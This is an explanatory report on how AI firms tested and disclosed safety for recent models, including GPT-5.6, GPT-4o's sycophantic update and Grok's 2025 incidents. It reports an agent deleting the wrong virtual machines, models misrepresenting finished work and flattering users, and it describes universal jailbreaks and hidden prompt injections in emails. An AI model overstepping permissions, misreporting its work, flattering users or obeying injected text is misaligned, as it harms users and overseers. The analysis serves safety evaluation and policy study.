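The most important new section covers jailbreaks. OpenAI worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. A serious cyberattack may take hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak each time will make slow progress.

Before the preview, OpenAI spent computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks:

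| Setup | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI improved the safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely weakened the model, so the later drop came from the safeguards. But the zero applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop, and a new attack could do better.

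In every round of testing, UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, including some that let the model work through long tasks such as developing an exploit. The institute often needed only hours to develop them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before general availability, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

The institute could read the exact policy and the safety monitor's reasoning, and see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. An ordinary attacker would lack these advantages, so "within hours" probably underestimates the time they would need. But a public model faces far more attackers, who have no deadline.

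Four private red-teaming organizations had similar access from June 3, more than three weeks before the preview began. They kept testing for over a month, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before the July launch, so it used the extra two weeks at least partly for safety work. The June card shows that the company's best automated attack now failed every time, but only the July card shows how quickly skilled people could find another that worked.

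OpenAI also tightened access to the most sensitive cyber abilities. Individuals in its program for verified defenders had to turn on stronger account security to keep that access. This makes sense because a stolen account with special permissions becomes more valuable once a model is public.

### Replaying old conversations

Both cards include forecasts from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's usual refusal tests consist of prompts that earlier models handled badly, so they don't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI replays old conversations:

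1. It takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.
2. It removes GPT-5.5's last answer and has Sol write a new one.
3. An automatic grader checks the new answers for forbidden content.
4. OpenAI repeats the process with GPT-5.5 writing the new answers, then compares the rates for the two models. Any bias that affects both simulations equally drops out.

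For Sol, the method predicted about as many violations overall as for GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers, while forbidden answers about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. One or both changes could be noise, because OpenAI used a lenient statistical test that would flag up to one in ten comparisons even if nothing had changed, and did not correct for making many comparisons.

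OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the simulated violation rates with the real ones. The median error, measured as the larger rate divided by the smaller, was 1.2. For a forecast of 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns, an error of 1.2 or less would put the true rate between about 7.2 (8.6 ÷ 1.2) and 10.3 (8.6 × 1.2). Half of the categories had larger errors, mostly those with rare violations. For deception and other misaligned behavior, the median error was 1.5.

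This check is easier than a real forecast, since the old conversations already contain the users' reactions to GPT-5.5. A better check would compare earlier forecasts with what happened. OpenAI could not do this fairly for the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card, because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

Still, the simulations are more likely than artificial tests to show how Sol will behave with users. Sol almost never reasoned about being graded or monitored during the simulations, although it did so fairly often in some other tests.

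The forecast is weakest on features. OpenAI excluded multimodal conversations, so the forecast doesn't cover a customer who sends the shoe shop a photograph. Separate image tests found no significant decline from earlier models, but they used deliberately harmful requests, so they can't show how common violations would be. A simulation based on past conversations also can't include anything users have never been able to do. Because Sol writes only the last answer, the method can't show how a whole conversation with Sol would have gone.

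OpenAI ran a more elaborate version for coding agents, using its own employees' past sessions. An agent's actions change files, so another model had to simulate the software's responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool responses. When OpenAI showed Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, Sol chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the simulation were perfect.

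In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented finished work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5, but in the coding sessions it more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Sol also took such actions in real use inside the company. In one case, an employee had authorized it to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others and may have lost someone's unsaved work.

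OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence causes this behavior, and noticed stronger effects when a system prompt told the model to keep going. A developer who adds such an instruction to get more work out of an agent should therefore expect more of this behavior.

### An agent that arrived on launch day

On July 9, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that runs on GPT-5.6 and can work on a project for hours. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes how the agent connects to email, calendars, Slack, Google Drive and other apps. Users can schedule tasks for it to do while they are away. On a desktop, it can browse the web and operate other programs by clicking and typing.

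None of this was part of the June preview, which did not include ChatGPT. The July card does not mention ChatGPT Work, even though the two were released the same day. That is a step back from 2025, when OpenAI published separate cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent.

Some of the card's tests apply to the new product. The prompt-injection test for connected apps covers one of its main risks. OpenAI also tested whether the models ask for confirmation while using a computer and avoid overwriting a user's files. For earlier models, OpenAI relied partly on cautious instructions to protect files, but it trained GPT-5.6 to protect them without those instructions. Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but equally well when the score also counted finishing the task.

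The launch announcement describes two more protections: users and administrators control what the agent can access, and "Auto-review" has another model check important actions before they happen. The announcement does not report how many harmful actions Auto-review catches or how many harmless ones it stops. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Work Promises Enterprise Automation* (Carey, 2026) reports that the product ships with automated red-team security evaluations, which the announcement does not mention. OpenAI may therefore have tested the agent more than its published results show.

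OpenAI's advice in the card is hard to reconcile with its advice in the announcement. In the card, OpenAI says it is important for users to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. But in the announcement, it promotes ChatGPT Work, which includes Codex technology, as a way to keep projects moving when nobody is at the computer. Requiring approval for important actions would reduce the conflict, but only for actions that the system identifies as important.

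The shoe shop might have the agent read suppliers' emails every morning and update its stock list. The 1.000 score for connected apps measures resistance to known attacks, but anyone can email the shop every day with a different hidden instruction each time. Gray Swan's later estimate for Sol, a 27.0 percent attack success rate with 15 attempts, comes from different scenarios but is probably a better guide to the risk from a persistent attacker.

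Sol's score for search and function calling was already lower, at 0.910. Terra scored 0.946 and Luna 0.897. OpenAI gave no GPT-5.5 score for this test, so readers can't tell whether Sol improved on its immediate predecessor.

Ultra mode has a smaller gap of the same kind. The cards do not mention it by name, although some tests come close to covering it. One hacking evaluation let Sol pursue many lines of investigation in parallel, and SecureBio watched Sol coordinate several agents on a scientific task. These tests measure what a group of agents can achieve, but not whether an agent that reads a hidden instruction passes it on to the others.

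### Stronger attacks, added in August

On August 3, OpenAI began to address the weakness of testing with known attacks by adding tests with a model called GPT-Red to the July card. GPT-Red learns to attack through self-play, training in which a model improves by competing against other models or copies of itself. It can invent new prompt injections and adapt them to its target's weaknesses.

The tests cover direct attacks by a user in a chat and indirect attacks through text from a third-party tool. GPT-Red controls only one message in the final attack. OpenAI measures the average share of attempts that succeed.

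An adaptive attacker is much more like a real one than a fixed list of attacks is. But an average over single attempts can hide a few attacks that nearly always work, as it probably did for Opus 4.6. OpenAI also added these tests 25 days after ChatGPT Work launched, so its first customers had to decide whether to use it before the results were available.

### One name, two versions

On August 6, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT to replace GPT-5.5 Instant for everyday chats. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore referred to one model in an ordinary chat and another in ChatGPT Work, and a firm that tested its instructions in one could get different results in the other.

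OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a separate card for these versions, came out the same day. It reports a significant decline on one of the most sensitive tests. The scores below come from the PDF version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Higher scores are better.

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, difficult conversations | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
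| Long conversations with a simulated user | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Stricter standards for teenagers | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Requests with images | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.909 |

In the long conversations, 9.9 percent of Sol's messages broke OpenAI's rules, three times the 3.3 percent rate of the model it replaced. The fixed conversations showed almost no change, so a company that ran only those would have missed the problem. Sol still did better than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 0.852. The June update had improved this behavior a lot, and Sol lost about half of that gain.

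OpenAI released Sol anyway, because it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm when it tested the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulated users are designed to be adversarial, so they may create situations that rarely occur in practice. If so, the test with real users is the better guide for most people, but a few vulnerable users may have the kind of long, difficult conversation that the simulation imitates.

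The online trial could also have been too small. Suppose that 20 in 100,000 answers normally break the rules, roughly the rate OpenAI forecast for mental health. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a threefold increase, OpenAI would need about 40,000 answers from each model. To detect an increase of one fifth, it would need more than 2 million. ChatGPT has enough users for a trial of either size, but OpenAI did not say in the card how large the trial was.

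OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest level of reasoning, which covers most use, and tested dangerous capabilities at the highest level, to find their upper limit. Paying customers also got a slider for choosing more reasoning, but the card has no refusal or self-harm scores for those higher settings.

OpenAI did not repeat one of the three biology tests for the "Critical" level, because the model had already scored below the threshold on the other two and a majority decides the rating. This was sound, since the third result could not have changed the outcome. OpenAI also skipped the tests of whether the model could speed up AI research, reasoning that its general abilities were similar to July's. That is less certain, but not unreasonable after four weeks.

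OpenAI ran its hacking tests on near-final checkpoints, as it had with o1. This time it disclosed this in the card from the start, and added that no later training had been designed to improve hacking ability. That makes an outdated result less likely but still possible, because training for other purposes can also make a model better at hacking.

Two omissions are harder to justify. The August card gives a prompt-injection score only for connected apps, where Sol again got 1.000, and leaves out the search and function-calling test on which the July version had done worse. It also reports that Sol became safer on dangerous biology requests, with the score for the most serious ones rising from 0.943 to 0.954, but gives no new score for harmless ones, so readers can't tell whether Sol got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more.

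### Later releases

In September, OpenAI updated the system card for GPT-6 Astra, as it had done for earlier models. The appendix on OpenAI's "dots" agents is the kind of document ChatGPT Work lacked in July. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also had a system card, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November. Anthropic kept separate public and partner configurations for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so readers still need to check which one a score applies to.

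New features also arrive between flagship models. OpenAI (2026) added computer use to its Agents API on September 29, with a browser that OpenAI runs. The developer's own app has to handle sign-ins and permission to visit websites, so part of the protection depends on software that OpenAI cannot test. The later GPT-6.1 Sol included a beta feature that let developers hand work to several agents. GPT-6.1 Terra, by contrast, became generally available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on October 26, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026).

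## Harm after a change: GPT-4o's April 2025 update and Grok

A model's safety can also change after it has left preview. OpenAI had offered GPT-4o to the public for almost a year when an update made it flatter ChatGPT users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed its chatbot Grok twice in 2025. After the first change, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and after the second it posted millions of sexualized images there. Each change affected a different part of the product:

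| Change | Kind of change | Reached users | First correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update in ChatGPT | New weights | April 24–25, 2025 | New system prompt on April 27, rollback from April 28 |
| Old instructions restored to Grok on X | New instructions, same weights | July 7, 2025 | Replies paused on July 8 |
| Photo editing with Grok on X | New feature | December 29, 2025 | Paying users only, from January 8 or 9, 2026 |

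### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI regularly gave GPT-4o more post-training to improve its personality and helpfulness. In part of this training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the model learns to write more like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

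Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

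OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers found it slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harmful requests from malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
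| A/B test | How a small group of users reacted to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings as one measure in such tests, and it had just trained the model partly on those ratings. People who enjoy flattery will tend to approve of it in both cases, so a larger trial would probably have produced the same result with less statistical uncertainty. The safety evaluations had a different gap, because they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user was trying to cause.

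None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers didn't name it either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague doubts against good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A suitable test would not have been hard to write. Anthropic's researchers had already published one in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a score on it. That test alone might not have been enough, since a model can reject a wrong answer and still praise someone for skipping meals. OpenAI also needed to test conversations in which the user wants approval for a bad idea.

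OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did later

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

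Later system cards suggest that OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. Its research on emotional reliance was not part of its launch process in 2025, but in 2026 it published emotional reliance scores in the GPT-Live card. It also published a card for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on the day it released them, whereas it had barely announced the April 2025 update. Emotional reliance is not the same as sycophancy, though, and a few cards can't show whether OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before every update.

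OpenAI's release of Sol in August 2026 is harder to reconcile with its promise to block launches. The company had committed to acting on warning signs "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", but it released Sol despite worse results in simulated self-harm conversations. That decision resembles the one it regretted in 2025, with two important differences. This time OpenAI had measured the problem and published the result, and its trial with real users checked for bad answers as well as whether people liked the model.

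### Sixteen hours of old instructions

Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI edited Grok's public instructions. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the company told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The instruction applied only to well-substantiated claims. On July 8, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

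xAI blamed something else. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The update changed code that runs before a post reaches the model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that one of these instructions led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

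If this is right, a few lines of text made the same weights far less safe overnight, which fits the earlier experiments with system prompts. But the programmer Ian Bicking, quoted in Willison (2025), thought it credulous to blame the prompt. In his view, a prompt tweak could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so its effect on Grok would show that xAI had a looser approach to safety.

The two explanations are compatible. The instructions may have triggered the posts, and weak safety training may have let the model produce them. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Microsoft's *Grok 4* page adds some support for Bicking, because Microsoft found the model less aligned than others it offered, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. However, xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, a day after the posts, so a different model may have written them.

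To catch this, xAI needed to send a sample of provocative posts through the whole live system each time it changed the code that assembles the prompt. Testing the weights before their original release could not have caught it, and neither could testing Grok with the instructions xAI had published, because Grok was receiving different ones. The shoe shop could have the same problem if a software update brought back last year's system prompt.

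xAI said afterwards that it had deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Its first statement, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes, also mentioned action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A check at that point is useful because it can stop a bad post whatever caused it. By xAI's account, the return of the old instructions was an accident that a test could have caught. The line about politically incorrect claims was a choice.

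### Grok 4's late model card

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company still hadn't published one more than a week later. The card that xAI eventually published lists its last update as August 20, 42 days after the release. It contains no separate test for hate speech and no discussion of the July posts.

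xAI relied heavily on the system prompt, using it to tell Grok 4 which requests to refuse, warn it about jailbreaks and ask it to be honest. With these protections, the API version answered almost no harmful requests, even with a jailbreak, and carried out 14 percent of harmful tasks in a test of agents. Prompt injections succeeded 2 percent of the time. On a test that pressures models to lie, the model still contradicted its own beliefs on 43 percent of the questions.

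xAI wrote that the system prompt "greatly reduces" harmful answers but gave no scores without it. Readers therefore can't tell how much of Grok 4's safety would disappear if the prompt changed by accident. After July, this was probably the most useful comparison xAI could have published.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a sensible protection for developers. In the API, xAI places a fixed reminder of its safety policy at the start of the system prompt and filters incoming requests. A developer who forgets to write safety instructions still gets some.

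### Photo editing on X

On December 29, 2025, X released a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, according to The Independent. A user could ask Grok's account to change a stranger's picture, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

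Many were sexualized pictures of women, and some were of children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, describe two estimates, one by their newspaper, The New York Times, and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group:

| | New York Times | CCDH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images examined | 525,000, posted January 1–7 | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 on |
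| Method | Two AI models, with some results checked by hand | AI-assisted analysis |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of anyone, including people in swimwear or underwear |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | 3.0 million in 11 days |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's overall total as 4.6 million images. The two groups' totals are close, so most of the gap between 1.8 and 3.0 million probably comes from what each group counted. Both estimates measure how much sexualized material Grok produced. As described, neither separates real people from invented ones or shows who had consented, so neither gives the number of victims.

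CCDH also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range.

Two reports give different rates for what appears to be the same smaller count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, citing Bloomberg, reports up to 6,700 an hour. The hourly figure is much closer to the Times estimate of 1.8 million images in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour.

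### Restrictions that left gaps

X first limited image creation on its platform to paying users, on January 8 according to the Times and January 9 according to The Independent. On January 14, X said Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

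Grok's problems continued for months. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters as finding that Grok still produced sexualized images when users said the person had not consented, but gives no date for the tests.

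xAI is now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports its side. The company said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, that it had promptly tightened protections, and that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place in Grok.

### What the companies had published beforehand

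xAI published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) six weeks before the photo-editing feature arrived. In the introduction, xAI describes safety testing largely similar to that for Grok 4, and the Grok 4 card includes no tests of generating or editing images. xAI did say in that earlier card that it filtered requests for child sexual abuse material in Grok 4's API and web versions.

X, as a very large platform, also has to assess its risks under EU law. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission asks in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) whether X assessed the new functions separately before launch.

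OpenAI had published test results when it released such a feature nine months earlier, in its addendum on GPT-4o's image output.

### Regulators and courts

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, 2026. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom could fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had not yet reached a decision and planned another update before the end of the year.

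Ofcom is investigating the platform but not xAI, which built the model. In February, it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told members of Parliament in October that the regulator had not known what Grok did with "nudification" until it investigated: "it just appeared" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). With a public safety report on the feature, Ofcom could at least have known what the tool did and which requests it was supposed to refuse.

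The European Commission opened its case on January 26, and on December 3 Vergnolle described it as still undecided. An EU ban on AI systems for making such images began to apply on December 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

On January 16, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary on November 23. Both states argue that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). Their claims remain unresolved.

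### A missed problem or a business decision?

Virginia's lawsuit alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", which xAI had chosen in order to attract users. If that is true, better tests would have changed little, because xAI would already have known that the safeguards were weak.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to produce nudity but agreed to put photographed people in revealing clothes. A tester would have found this within minutes by uploading an ordinary photograph and making a simple request for a bikini. It looks more like someone set the limit in the wrong place than like Grok had no safeguards at all, although the pattern could also be a side effect of training.

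The company says, however, that it forbids the images of children, which made up about 0.5 percent of CCDH's sample. At that rate, a reviewer who looked at 600 random images would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A modest daily check should therefore have revealed them long before X's first restriction.

After the images had spread across X, we can learn more from the company's decisions than from its tests. It first limited the feature to paying users, then blocked the worst uses on X but left them available in the app. Those were policy choices, but they don't prove that executives planned the outcome before launch. Understaffing may be part of the explanation. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

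### xAI's model cards in 2026

xAI kept publishing cards after the image scandal. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, sorts its safety tests into malicious use and loss of control, and separately assesses weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The Grok 4.5 card has a different emphasis. In it, xAI describes the primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, and says that it does not restrict any legitimate use.

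The next card, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), came out on August 12 and opens with a changelog, which at least makes corrections easy to find. Five days after publication, xAI corrected results on four tests, including those for self-harm and honesty, so a developer who had chosen the model using the original scores had reason to check the corrected ones.

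## What company policies and laws require when a model changes

Most rules on frontier AI treat a preview as a release, because they depend on who can use the model rather than what the company calls it. They are much vaguer about new features. Under both the company policies and California's law, the company largely decides whether a change is big enough to need new tests or a new report. The rules also deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so a company could add a feature that makes ordinary misuse much easier without triggering any of the rules.

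### OpenAI and "significant new features"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest wording on features. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, with no exception for previews. It also covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, or adding "significant new features".

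This comes with two conditions. The change must make OpenAI's existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable", and there must be a plausible chance that the new deployment reaches a danger threshold with risks that OpenAI's existing safeguards work doesn't address. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the framework applies. The group also recommends whether to deploy, but senior management can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the process.

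OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its other safety work covers whether a model answers harmful questions about photographs or leaks a customer's address.

The framework partly solves the problem of missing features for the risks it covers. OpenAI aims to test a model at its most capable settings, with the best available scaffolding and almost no refusals. If OpenAI does this for a text-only preview, it has measured what the model can do with tools, so switching the tools on later may not make the old report out of date. But OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

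In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" but does not define the term. When it announced the framework, it promised to keep publishing findings "with each frontier model release", and its examples of past releases included Operator and deep research. Both are agents, so OpenAI seemed to count a new product as a release. By that standard, OpenAI should have published separate results for ChatGPT Work when it launched in July 2026. OpenAI could reply that the GPT-5.6 card, published the same day, covered the severe risks.

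OpenAI may soon replace this text. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company began a rewrite after it found that its upcoming Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking, and after another unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks on September 1, it still linked to the 2025 framework, in which it had written that it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level.

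The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". The post objected that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the policy wasn't much of a commitment. The wording on features has a similar weakness, since OpenAI decides what counts as "significant" and "reasonably applicable".

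### Anthropic reports by the calendar

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has publicly deployed by a chosen date. Unlike system cards, Risk Reports do not come out with each new model. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. This applies even if the model is called a preview, but it might not apply if only a few chosen partners can use the model, because such a model is not obviously "publicly" deployed. A separate rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of a model it uses internally within 30 days, but only if the model poses significantly greater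 risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview on the day it introduced the model, so whether the release counted as public hardly mattered.

Adding a feature to an existing model triggers neither rule, so Anthropic would normally cover it in the next Risk Report. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic added computer use the day after one report's cutoff and published the following report six months after the first, the public would wait about seven months for an account of the change, unless Anthropic chose to include newer information in the first report or update the system card.

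Changes to safeguards get more attention. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy differences, usually in the next one. If it removed a classifier that the report had described, it would eventually have to disclose the removal, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the judgment calls about what the policy means. About once a year, an outside organization checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, requests one. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, calls "highly capable" a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP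 v3.0*. Image input would not come close to meeting that bar.

The advantage of a schedule is that nobody has to decide whether each small change matters, because Anthropic has to re-examine the whole model within months anyway.

### Google tests first deployments and new versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) requires a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, with no exception for models labelled "experimental" or "preview". However, Google can skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

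Google has to repeat the assessment for a later version only if both of these are true:

1. The version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
2. Google believes that this could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

After each round of post-training, Google compares versions on measures such as size, the types of input they handle and general benchmark scores. It may add a few automated tests for dangerous capabilities. This process works well for updated weights, but a company can switch on a feature without any post-training. Google's wording doesn't make clear whether the same weights with a new tool would count as a "subsequent version".

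Google also partly addresses this problem by trying to include in its early tests the scaffolding and other additions that people are likely to use with the model. Its first assessment may therefore already cover computer use, so Google may have followed its policy when it added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash without updating the model card.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomed the clearer account of when Google reassesses its models, but criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment and for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell who would decide that a new feature needs no tests.

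### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a company places a general-purpose model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. A public preview therefore counts, and a preview for a few European business customers probably does too.

Providers must keep technical documentation up to date, including a list of the types of input and output the model handles. Adding image input would change that list, whether or not it affected safety. Regulators can request the documentation, and firms that build on the model receive a shorter version, but the provider doesn't have to publish either.

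Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful models have extra duties: they must test the models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act doesn't list the changes that call for new tests. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and must update it if something materially undermines that explanation.

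OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI applies this. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how it meets the new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its main policy. The governance framework gives three examples of reasons to update a report:

- Further post-training materially changes what the model can do.
- "The model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk."
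- A serious incident occurs.

The example about integrations is the most relevant to features, because connecting an unchanged model to a browser or a user's email could require a new report if it increased a systemic risk enough. The Code's rule on the order of testing and release is the strictest covered here. A company that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new risk assessment and report before putting the changed model on the market.

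The governance framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. That level of harm is far below the one in the Preparedness Framework, but far above most of what could go wrong in an ordinary business such as a shop.

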